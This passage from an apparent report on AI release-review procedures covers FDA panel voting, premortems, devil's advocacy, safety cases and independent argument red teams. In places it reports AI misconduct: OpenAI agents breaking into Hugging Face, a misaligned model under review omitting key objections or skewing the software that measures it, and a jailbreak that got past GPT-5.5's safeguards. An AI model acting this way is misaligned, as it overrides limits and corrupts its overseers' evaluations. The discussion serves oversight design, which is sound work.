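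(0.4 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 8/3

which is a probability of 73%, so she votes yes. The researchers call this a herd vote.

Newham and Midjord estimated that about half the members were willing to vote against their own assessment in this way, but only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes. The difference is plausible because a member's own reading will often agree with the earlier votes or be strong enough to outweigh them. Temporary members were more open to influence than regular ones (55% compared with 38%), which matters for a review body that invites an outsider for a single case. The 9% comes from simulations with the fitted model, so it depends on the assumption that members divide into those who are willing to herd and those who are not. In the same simulations, voting in turn did the most damage when members had poor information, as reviewers of a new AI model often do.

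Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, were less convinced that conformity explained the unanimous votes. They read the transcripts of 13 meetings held shortly before the reform, which covered 38 questions and 737 individual votes. Seventeen of the questions ended in unanimous votes. Close votes were rare and large majorities common, so they thought most of the unanimity came from experts who really agreed.

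They also found that members who voted aloud under the old rule could attach conditions, so the committee counted answers to different questions as if they were the same. In February 2005 a committee voted on whether the benefits and risks of Vioxx, which its maker had withdrawn, supported selling it in the United States. Seventeen members voted yes, but six of them qualified their votes with statements such as "Yes, but only for children". A release reviewer who votes "yes, if monitoring covers every customer" is also answering a different question, and the chair should turn that condition into a separate question.

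Some vote changes under the old rule were reasonable. In a 2005 vote on a warning label for the asthma drug formoterol, one member switched from no to yes because "my colleagues also have expressed the caveat that caused me to vote no". A second written round gives members the same chance to respond to what they have heard. Urfalino and Costa (2015) pointed out in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* that the reform changed both the order of voting and the practice of voting aloud. Comparing votes before and after the reform cannot fully separate the two effects.

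A larger study, *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, covered 1,091 questions at 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and suggests that the new rule worked largely by improving the discussion before the vote. Members who can't see how colleagues vote before voting themselves have more reason to ask them what they know. After the reform, members addressed 9.9% of their questions to one another by name, up from 8.0%, and shared the speaking time more equally. The discussions also ranged more widely, judging by how much the words in the transcripts varied in meaning. This wider range accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity, and the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

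The committees' advice also seems to have improved. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of 70 (8.6%) later left the market over safety or effectiveness under the old rule, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under the new one. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, the share that later needed one fell from 14 of 43 (32.6%) to 6 of 68 (8.8%). The committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before, so they had not simply become more cautious. However, the reform applied to every committee at once, so the researchers had no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Problems had also had less time to appear in the newer drugs. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant but the fall in withdrawals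 did not.

Changing how a panel votes does not remove the effect of speaking order. RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a study by Broniatowski and Magee of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or simultaneously. Copying during the vote would tend to put later speakers in the majority, so it does not explain this result. Early speakers may have set the terms of the discussion. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason to collect judgements before anyone speaks.

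In its guidance, the FDA explains that it did not make the votes secret because people should be able to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it is. Urfalino and Costa clarify this choice with a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A secret ballot protects voters from someone who might punish them for their vote, but it has no effect on voters who gain from the result. Many employees of an AI company are in both positions, because they have a manager to please and shares that may rise after a launch. Leaving names off during the discussion and adding them to the record afterwards is a reasonable compromise, although it doesn't protect a member whose manager reads the record.

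### Committing to a view before the discussion

FDA members vote after hours of discussion, so the reform cannot show what happens when people commit to a judgement beforehand. Experiments on the Delphi method, which Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999, offer more relevant evidence. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of individual judgements in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, and many of the studies tested students on general-knowledge questions. A review body should expect some benefit from a structured procedure without assuming that it must follow Delphi exactly.

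Agreement in a Delphi exercise is also poor evidence that the group is right. Fred Woudenberg concluded in a 1991 review that panels reach consensus mainly because members move towards the group's average once they see it. Asking members to explain each change makes this easier to spot. If B in the example had moved from 8% to 35% and written only that the others' estimates were higher, the analyst should have given the new estimate little weight.

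Writing down an answer makes people less likely to follow a crowd. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines while other people appeared to give wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgement went along with the wrong answers much less often. Their first judgement was usually correct, so sticking to it helped them, but a reviewer who starts with a mistaken estimate may defend it just as stubbornly.

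Sharing preferences before a discussion may make a group less attentive to the evidence. *Inside the Jury* (1983), by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, describes how some mock juries began with a ballot and then argued for and against verdicts, while others put off voting and examined the evidence more thoroughly. The juries chose their own approach, so the more careful ones may have preferred to wait. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found more direct evidence in experiments published in 2010. People who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that followed and made worse decisions.

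These findings complicate the procedure but do not rule it out. Because of them, the analyst should circulate the reasons, and any new facts, before the numbers. Members should also give probabilities instead of a verdict on release, because it is probably easier for someone to change their mind if they can move from 10% to 35% without admitting that they were on the wrong side.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

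At least one AI company has used written staff judgements as the main evidence on a capability threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Most of the automated tests could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, Anthropic relied primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold (Anthropic, 2026). The staff had to say whether there was a better than even chance that, within three months, improvements to the software and tools around the model could make it a "drop-in replacement" for such a researcher.

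Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely with such improvements, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. According to the system card, each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

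The answers did not fully support that result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. It proposed a more accurate description: one participant had not directly answered, and the other 15 put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to correct its Risk Report accordingly.

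The survey also did not show how confident the staff were. The lowest answer they could choose was "<50% chance", so 16 people who each put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as 16 who put it at 1%. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage. The averages Anthropic published have a similar weakness. Staff estimated that the model increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 answered and only one said 700%, leaving out that person would lower the mean to about 115%.

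The results also depend on whom Anthropic asks. Its earlier surveys focused on the staff who used its models most, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people who seldom use a model cannot judge it well. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off and wanted to ask a wider range of staff in future. The change also makes the surveys hard to compare, since a lower estimate may come from different respondents rather than a weaker model.

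METR thought that the wording could have biased answers downward. Staff read at the start of the questionnaire that it was one of the main inputs on ruling the higher threshold "out or in". The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic had also not decided in advance how many positive answers would mean that a model had crossed the threshold, although it broadly expected such a model to receive many.

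The follow-up conversations are harder to judge. It is sensible to ask respondents who contradict themselves what they meant, and the "yes, but" votes at the FDA show the problem with not asking. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. METR also thought staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed these five hard, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

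One-sided checking can distort a result even when nobody feels pressured. Suppose a fifth of the five people who first answered positively and a fifth of the 11 who answered negatively had misread the question and would switch once someone explained it. One positive answer would become negative, and about two negative answers would become positive. Checking everyone would raise the number of positive answers from five to about six, but checking only those who first answered positively would lower it to four.

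The five may also have known something that the other 11 did not. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 used an experimental set of tools to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. This was more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard tools, and well above the 300-fold speedup that the company equated with 40 hours of expert work. In a Delphi exercise, the 11 would have read the five's reasons and then judged again. The system card does not describe such an exchange.

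Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Reviewers deciding before a launch don't have those months of evidence, so they depend more on the quality of the survey. Anthropic could still clarify answers by sending all respondents the same written follow-up, preferably from someone with no stake in the launch, and could publish both the first and final answers. If questioning everyone takes too long, it could question the outliers and an equal number of randomly chosen colleagues from the majority.

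## Devil's advocates and premortems

Written judgements bring out disagreements that members already have. If all seven first estimates are low, the analyst has little to put before the meeting, and nobody can tell whether the case for release is sound or merely unchallenged. Three exercises make people look for objections they might not otherwise raise. In devil's advocacy, one or two members attack the plan, whatever they believe. In dialectical inquiry, two sides argue for rival plans based on opposite assumptions. In a premortem, everyone assumes the plan has failed and writes down why. A review body can run any of them within a few days, without the separate access to the model that an independent team needs.

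### Running the exercises

Suppose a company wants to sell a new model, Kestrel, to all its business customers. Kestrel is good enough at finding security flaws to cross the company's cybersecurity threshold, so staff propose releasing it with three safeguards: the model refuses requests to attack other people's systems, the company checks customers' identities, and monitoring software flags suspicious accounts for staff to review. The timings are suggestions for an approval body with seven members.

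Devil's advocacy needs about two hours of meeting time and a day of preparation:

1. The staff who propose the release write two pages setting out the plan, the assumptions behind it and the evidence for each assumption.
2. The chair assigns two members as advocates. They study the evidence file for a day and write a critique, without having to suggest a better plan.
3. The advocates present the critique for 20 minutes. The proposers answer for 20 minutes, while the other members only ask questions.
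4. The proposers revise the plan and the advocates attack the new version, until both sides know which assumptions have survived.
5. The analyst records each objection, the answer to it, and whether the advocates accept that answer.

The devil's advocates reviewing Kestrel might notice that the outside testers who failed to get past its refusals had only one account each. A real attacker could spread the work over 50 accounts so that none looked suspicious. The proposers might then promise to link accounts that share a payment card, and the advocates could ask whether anyone has tested that method.

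Dialectical inquiry begins with the same two pages but takes about half a day. The second side reverses the most important assumptions and designs the best plan it can as if the reversed versions were true. For example, if it assumes that attackers use many accounts and that staff take a whole weekend to answer an alert, it might propose releasing Kestrel to 50 well-known customers for the first month. The two sides debate until they agree on a list of assumptions, and the whole body then writes a plan based on that list. The extra work gives members an alternative to choose, which is useful when a body that finds the safeguards insufficient has to recommend something that would suffice, as at OpenAI.

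The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem and described it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. For the next few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally consider impolitic. Starting with the project manager, members take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete. The project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan. *Pre-Mortem*, an instruction sheet from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, adds that the team should address the two or three most worrying items first, hold another meeting about the rest, and reread the list every three or four months.

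Kestrel's chair might say, "It is six months after the launch. Criminals have used Kestrel to shut down a hospital, and we have withdrawn it." One member writes that the criminals stole a real customer's password, which made the identity check useless. Another writes that an update in the second month weakened Kestrel's refusals and that nobody repeated the tests. The exercise takes about an hour. A review body may prefer to have its most junior member speak first, instead of the project manager, though the order matters less when people have already written down their reasons.

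| | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry | Premortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | One day for two advocates | One or two days for the second side | Reading the plan |
| Who criticises | The advocates | Each side criticises the other | Everybody, including the proposers |
| Written output | The critique, the answers and the objections still open | Two plans, the agreed assumptions and a final plan | A list of causes of failure, each with an owner and a remedy |
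| Main weakness | Members may treat the critique as a performance | It is slow, and the second plan may be artificial | The list may not change the decision |

Klein argues that the premortem makes criticism safe. In one project to give military planners new software, a team member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out during the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. McDermott (2023) describes a similar experience in a class Klein taught. Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke, including McDermott, who had noticed oddities in the order of events.

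### Experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus-seeking. They gave small groups of business students a strategy case to solve. Under the two adversarial methods, half of each group challenged the other half's work, while the consensus groups discussed the case until they agreed. Judges rated the recommendations and underlying assumptions from both adversarial methods above those from consensus, and rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A review body meets many times, so a method its members dislike may become a formality.

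*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) examined how well groups used their members' abilities. Groups that used either adversarial method made significantly better recommendations than their members had on average, but consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison over several sessions with fast-rising middle managers, and both adversarial methods again did better than consensus.

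It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers ran simulated companies. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants also liked it best, contrary to the earlier experiments. Valacich and Schwenk concluded from two decades of research that both methods improve on unchallenged expert advice. In Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, the evidence was stronger for devil's advocacy. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as showing that individuals made better judgements when exposed to a devil's advocate.

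In many of the studies available to Schwenk, people worked alone and read a written critique before predicting a figure from several clues. These tasks have a correct answer, so they measure accuracy, but they leave out the influence of rank, career concerns and other group members. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and questioned whether the earlier experiments had set up the two methods properly. The group experiments resemble a release meeting more closely but rely on judges' ratings of a business plan. Neither kind of experiment tested whether a group would reject a dangerous proposal that its leader wanted to approve.

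### Where the 30 per cent figure comes from

Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He cited a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Many accounts of the premortem repeat the figure, sometimes less accurately. For instance, the Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* says that people who use the technique have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes".

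Collins points out in *The premortem* that the original study, by Mitchell and her colleagues, found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The study did not assess the quality of the reasons. A reviewer who would normally think of ten ways for Kestrel to fail might therefore think of 13, but the extra three could be far-fetched. The finding does support the part of the procedure in which the chair announces the failure as a fact instead of asking what might go wrong.

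Other researchers have measured confidence in a plan. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Confidence rose again when the students went on to think of solutions, and rose most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students judged a plan for dealing with an email about a security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

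Lower confidence is useful only if people were overconfident, and it does not show that they can now tell good plans from bad ones. Suppose a body reviews ten models, two of them dangerous, and approves any model whose estimated risk is below 20%. At first it estimates a 10% risk for every model and would approve all ten. A premortem then raises every estimate to 25%. The estimates are now closer to the true rate of 20%, but the body blocks the eight safe models along with the two dangerous ones. It would make better decisions only if the premortem raised the estimates more for the dangerous models than for the safe ones.

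One experiment measured the quality of the risks people found. Collins describes how, in 2016, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team was trained in either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method a team had used scored its work. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were better at spotting the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that people identify the correct reasons, though the teams did not have to decide whether to go ahead.

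Premortems may also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results or tried to reach personal goals. The exercise reduced overconfidence, but participants blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. Kestrel's reviewers could make the same mistake by blaming mostly foreign hackers and careless customers. The chair can counter this by asking everyone for at least one cause within the company's control, such as a test that nobody ran.

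A premortem may produce a good list of risks without changing the plan. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams with 68 members. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their designs. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that the technique was very good at bringing out risks. But EFCOG chose the practice for review because people at the site already considered it a success, so its conclusion is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. A release review body should at least write down its recommendation before and after a premortem, since otherwise it cannot know whether the premortem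 made any difference.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for decades that role-played dissent is much less effective than sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants considered how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant learned on the first ballot that two others shared her preference for a low sum. A third person either agreed, sincerely argued for a high sum, or argued for a high sum because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The last two conditions used the same scripted arguments, so only the apparent sincerity differed. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for their original view.

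*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a better-designed devil's advocate role would do as well as authentic dissent. Some groups knew that the advocate held the assigned view, some knew that the advocate did not, and some were not told either way. The study measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Authentic dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, for *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate*, that real disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, but that people cannot argue with someone who is only pretending.

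Most of the evidence that sincere disagreement helps groups find the right answer comes from Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues. In 2002 he, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied how groups of managers and employees searched for information before a business decision. Groups that agreed from the start preferred articles that supported their choice. Real differences of opinion reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three tried to choose the best of four job candidates in a hidden profile task. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed at the start did better, even when every member's first choice was wrong. A dissenter can therefore help even when mistaken, because disagreement makes everyone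 examine the facts.

These results show that a company should prefer a real doubter to an assigned critic when it has one. But a body drawn from a few teams may contain nobody who doubts the plan, and any doubters may be afraid for their careers. In those cases the realistic alternative to a devil's advocate is no dissent, and the 1986 experiment found that an assigned critic was better than consensus. An assignment also makes it safer for people who really disagree to speak. An engineer who would not tell the head of product that the monitoring is poor can say so when the chair asks everyone to imagine that the launch failed and explain why.

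Calling someone a devil's advocate can make a sincere objection easier to dismiss, because the group can attribute it to the role. George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely and repeatedly argued against escalating the Vietnam War in the mid-1960s. James Thomson, who worked in the same administration, wrote in 1968 that colleagues came to treat Ball as the resident devil's advocate. They invited him to speak, felt that they had given the other side a fair hearing, and carried on with the war.

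Some evidence supports combining real and assigned dissent. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked people how they would divide money between two options, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. They also assigned a devil's advocate in some groups. The tendency to keep investing in a losing option fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate. Perhaps assigning an advocate led the group to spend more time and attention on its real disagreement, though the paper also discusses whether persisting was irrational.

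To apply this, a chair can check the private estimates from the previous section to see whether anyone is worried. If member G puts the risk of Kestrel at 80%, the analyst can ask G confidentially whether he or she would like to write the critique, and offer time and help. The record should state that G believes the critique. If nobody on the body is worried, the chair can look for a doubter among the testers who worked with the model. The chair should appoint someone to play devil's advocate only if that search fails, and should choose a different person each time, as Janis advised. The premortem suits all of these cases because nobody has to admit which reasons they believe.

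### Israel's devil's advocate office

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent version of this role for decades. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli intelligence analysts had seen many signs of an attack but explained them away because they were convinced that Egypt was not ready for war. After the war, the intelligence directorate set up a small review department nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

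Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the office in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Its officers criticise the analysts' assessments and write papers arguing for the opposite conclusion. They also examine sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defence establishment considers unlikely. Their memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision-makers. Kuperwasser wrote that the office employs experienced officers whom the analysts respect, which should make its criticism harder to ignore. He had been one of the people it criticised, so he knew its work well, but he had an interest in presenting the directorate's reforms as a success. The directorate has not published the number of assessments that changed after the office objected, which would be the best measure of the office's influence.

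The office did not prevent a second major surprise, the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023. The Israeli military had already obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, but officers judged it to be beyond the group's ability. The prevailing view was that Hamas did not want a war. Israeli news outlets later reported that the head of the review department had warned in writing, in the weeks before the attack, that Hamas might start a confrontation. The warning, as reported, was general and did not forecast the invasion. If the reports are accurate, the office challenged the right assumption and had the access it needed, but its readers did not change their minds.

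One possible reason lies in the job itself. Suppose that 10% of assessments are seriously wrong, and that a permanent advocate objects to all of the wrong ones and to 95% of the sound ones. A reader who learns only that the office has objected should raise the chance of a serious error from 10% to

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.105

or about 10.5%. Now suppose that an ordinary analyst objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and to 10% of the sound ones. This analyst misses many errors, but an objection from him raises the chance to 40%. The fact that a professional critic disagrees therefore tells a busy leader almost nothing, and the leader has to read the argument to learn anything. A permanent advocate on a release review body could partly solve this problem by adding to each critique a sincere estimate of how likely the objection is to be right.

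### Language models as critics

A language model can write a critique in minutes and has no career that dissent could harm. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested language models as devil's advocates in a randomised experiment published in 2024. Groups made decisions using recommendations from an AI system, and some groups also had a language model as devil's advocate. The researchers varied whether it could hold a conversation and whether it argued against the AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that a model arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, following it when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Participants rated the conversational versions as better and more collaborative, and the devil's advocate did not usually add much to their workload. For a release review body, this suggests having the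 model challenge the summary of the test results rather than the majority's opinion.

In 2025, Soohwan Lee and colleagues formed 12 groups of four, each with three members in senior roles and one in a junior role, and had every group make decisions with and without a language model that raised counterarguments. The model made the atmosphere more flexible, and everyone was more satisfied with the process and the result, especially the junior members. The researchers measured how people felt about the decisions, so the experiment does not show that the groups made better ones. Lee's team also designed a system in which the model presents a junior member's objection as its own. This hides who raised the objection, but Nemeth's results suggest that the group may therefore take it less seriously.

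More direct evidence about accuracy comes from an exercise that resembles dialectical inquiry. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. Human judges who had not read the story but could see quotations from it chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The story contained the answer to each question, but if nobody has tested whether Kestrel's monitoring can link 50 accounts, two models can debate the point at length without adding any evidence.

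A company that uses its own model as the critic also risks a biased review. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models tended to rate their own writing above texts that human readers considered equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own writing, the stronger this preference was. Staff at AI companies use models to draft and analyse documents, so a model asked to attack a safety report may be judging text it wrote. The developer also controls the critic's training and instructions. A critic closely related to the model under review may have learned to misjudge the same dangers, which makes their errors more correlated, just as adding a reviewer from the same team does.

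If the model under review is misaligned, using it as a critic is riskier still, because it might leave out the objection that matters. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a related risk. Anthropic staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it, and the company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how people measure it.

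Using another developer's model as the critic would avoid much of this, but it would show a competitor's system the details of dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The company could instead run another developer's openly available model on its own computers. That model may be less capable than the company's best, but somewhat weaker arguments are probably worth accepting in return for more independent ones. Whichever model the company uses, the analyst should require every objection to cite a passage in the evidence file or name a missing test, and should discard those that are plainly wrong. Otherwise, because a model can produce 100 objections as easily as ten, the one that would have changed the decision may be overlooked. Each remaining objection also needs a human member to argue for it, because the final decider can question a person about how strongly they believe it.

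## Independent teams that attack the safety argument

A critic inside the meeting usually has a day or two and works from the file that the company's staff wrote. An independent team can spend weeks on the same release, read the raw results and ask for new tests. AI companies already invite many outsiders, called model red teams, to attack their models. Far fewer people work on argument red teams, which attack the reasoning that leads from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release.

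### Attacking the model or the argument

Suppose five outside teams try to make Kestrel, the invented model from the previous section, break into a computer system. Four fail, one succeeds, and the company fixes the weakness that team found. The case for release also depends on the assumptions that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, that customers will get the version the testers attacked, and that monitoring will catch anyone who gets through. No team examined these assumptions, because each had the job of breaking the model, and a sixth team with the same job would not examine them either. With five reports in hand, the review body may still feel that outsiders have examined the release thoroughly.

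Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, after six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. The institute had succeeded as a model red team, but it could not run the tests it needed to check the final version itself. It therefore could not confirm that the repair worked, and the case for release then depended on that claim.

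OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside help: independent tests of dangerous capabilities, trials in which experts use the model on tasks from their own field, and reviews of the company's methods. Only the reviews of methods come close to attacking the safety argument, so a company can list many outside partners without having asked any of them whether its evidence supports its conclusion.

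### A worked safety case

An argument red team needs a written argument to attack, and a safety case provides one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and notes that they can also inform decisions about use inside the company.

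A full safety case contains many claims that support one another. The table shows one claim from Kestrel's, with invented numbers.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Monitoring will miss no more than 1 in 100 attempts to use Kestrel for a serious attack |
| Evidence | Staff simulated 60 attacks, and the monitoring flagged all of them |
| Objection | The people who built the monitoring also designed the attacks, so they may have tested only the kinds they had prepared for |
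| Evidence that would answer it | People who don't know how the monitoring works stage 300 varied attacks on the version customers will get, and the monitoring flags them all |

The number of attacks matters as well as who designs them. If the monitoring missed 4% of attacks, four times the claimed limit, it would still have a 0.96⁶⁰, or about 9%, chance of flagging all 60, so a perfect score does not rule out a miss rate that high. With 300 attacks and a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of a perfect score is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence for the claim. But the original designers would not answer the objection by staging another 240 attacks of the same kinds.

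The objection defeats the claim by showing that the evidence does not support it. The team does not have to show that Kestrel will hurt anyone. The company then has to find better evidence, improve the monitoring or argue that a higher miss rate is acceptable. This keeps the burden of proof on the developer, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who opposed launching.

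Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and look for evidence that it is. An argument red team can reduce this bias by listing the ways a release could cause severe harm before it reads the company's case, and then checking which ones the case leaves out.

### Setting up the team

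The team's mandate should let it choose which claims to attack and add claims that the safety argument omits. If Kestrel's product staff ask the team only whether the monitoring test was statistically sound, they may never hear that nobody has tested the identity checks.

The team also needs the raw results, conversations with the people who ran the tests, and a way to run its own tests. Wide access is of little use without enough time to analyze the material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated on site for two days at first and six in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the output of these agents was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

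A company can work out when the team should start by counting back from the release decision. If the team needs two weeks to study Kestrel's case and another three to run the 300 new attacks, it must start at least five weeks before the decision. With only one week, it could describe the test it wanted but not run it. Objections take the least work to address before staff have run any tests, when the case is just a list of claims and planned evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason to start early: some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, also points out that the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model.

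The independent team should send its findings to the review body and the final decider at the same time, with a copy to the board's safety committee. The people who wrote the safety case can reply to the findings but should not edit them before they are sent. The team's right to publish makes a serious objection harder for the company to ignore, although a full report might expose trade secrets or help attackers. As a compromise, the company could remove sensitive evidence but not the conclusion, and the team could state publicly how much the missing evidence matters.

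The review body must also ensure that each finding is answered, because otherwise a company could ignore it. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its staff had retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Most outsiders could not afford to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise the methods over several weeks. Their comments changed the final experiments, and the company recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. A review body could require the same before every vote, and ask the independent team whether it accepts each answer.

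### Anthropic's reviewed reports

Anthropic has an internal team with much of this mandate, the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024. Its task is to find flaws in the company's own alignment techniques and evaluations. Its members are employees, so they can see a great deal of internal information, but they also share colleagues, assumptions and a financial interest with the people whose work they criticise.

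In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might act on its own against the company's intentions and contribute to a later catastrophe. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4 and concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published it alongside reviews by the stress-testing team and by METR, the evaluation organisation. Both reviewers largely accepted the risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it. It is useful for a review body to judge the conclusion and the argument separately, because a weak argument can reach the right conclusion about one model and may fail when the company applies it to the next.

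METR saw the passages that Anthropic planned to redact, sent written questions and interviewed employees. One set of questions helped Anthropic discover a misunderstanding among its staff about how its training might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Reading a finished document would probably not have revealed this. METR stressed, however, that it had criticised Anthropic's case rather than gathering evidence and building its own. A reviewer in this position can easily miss a danger that the developer never thought to discuss.

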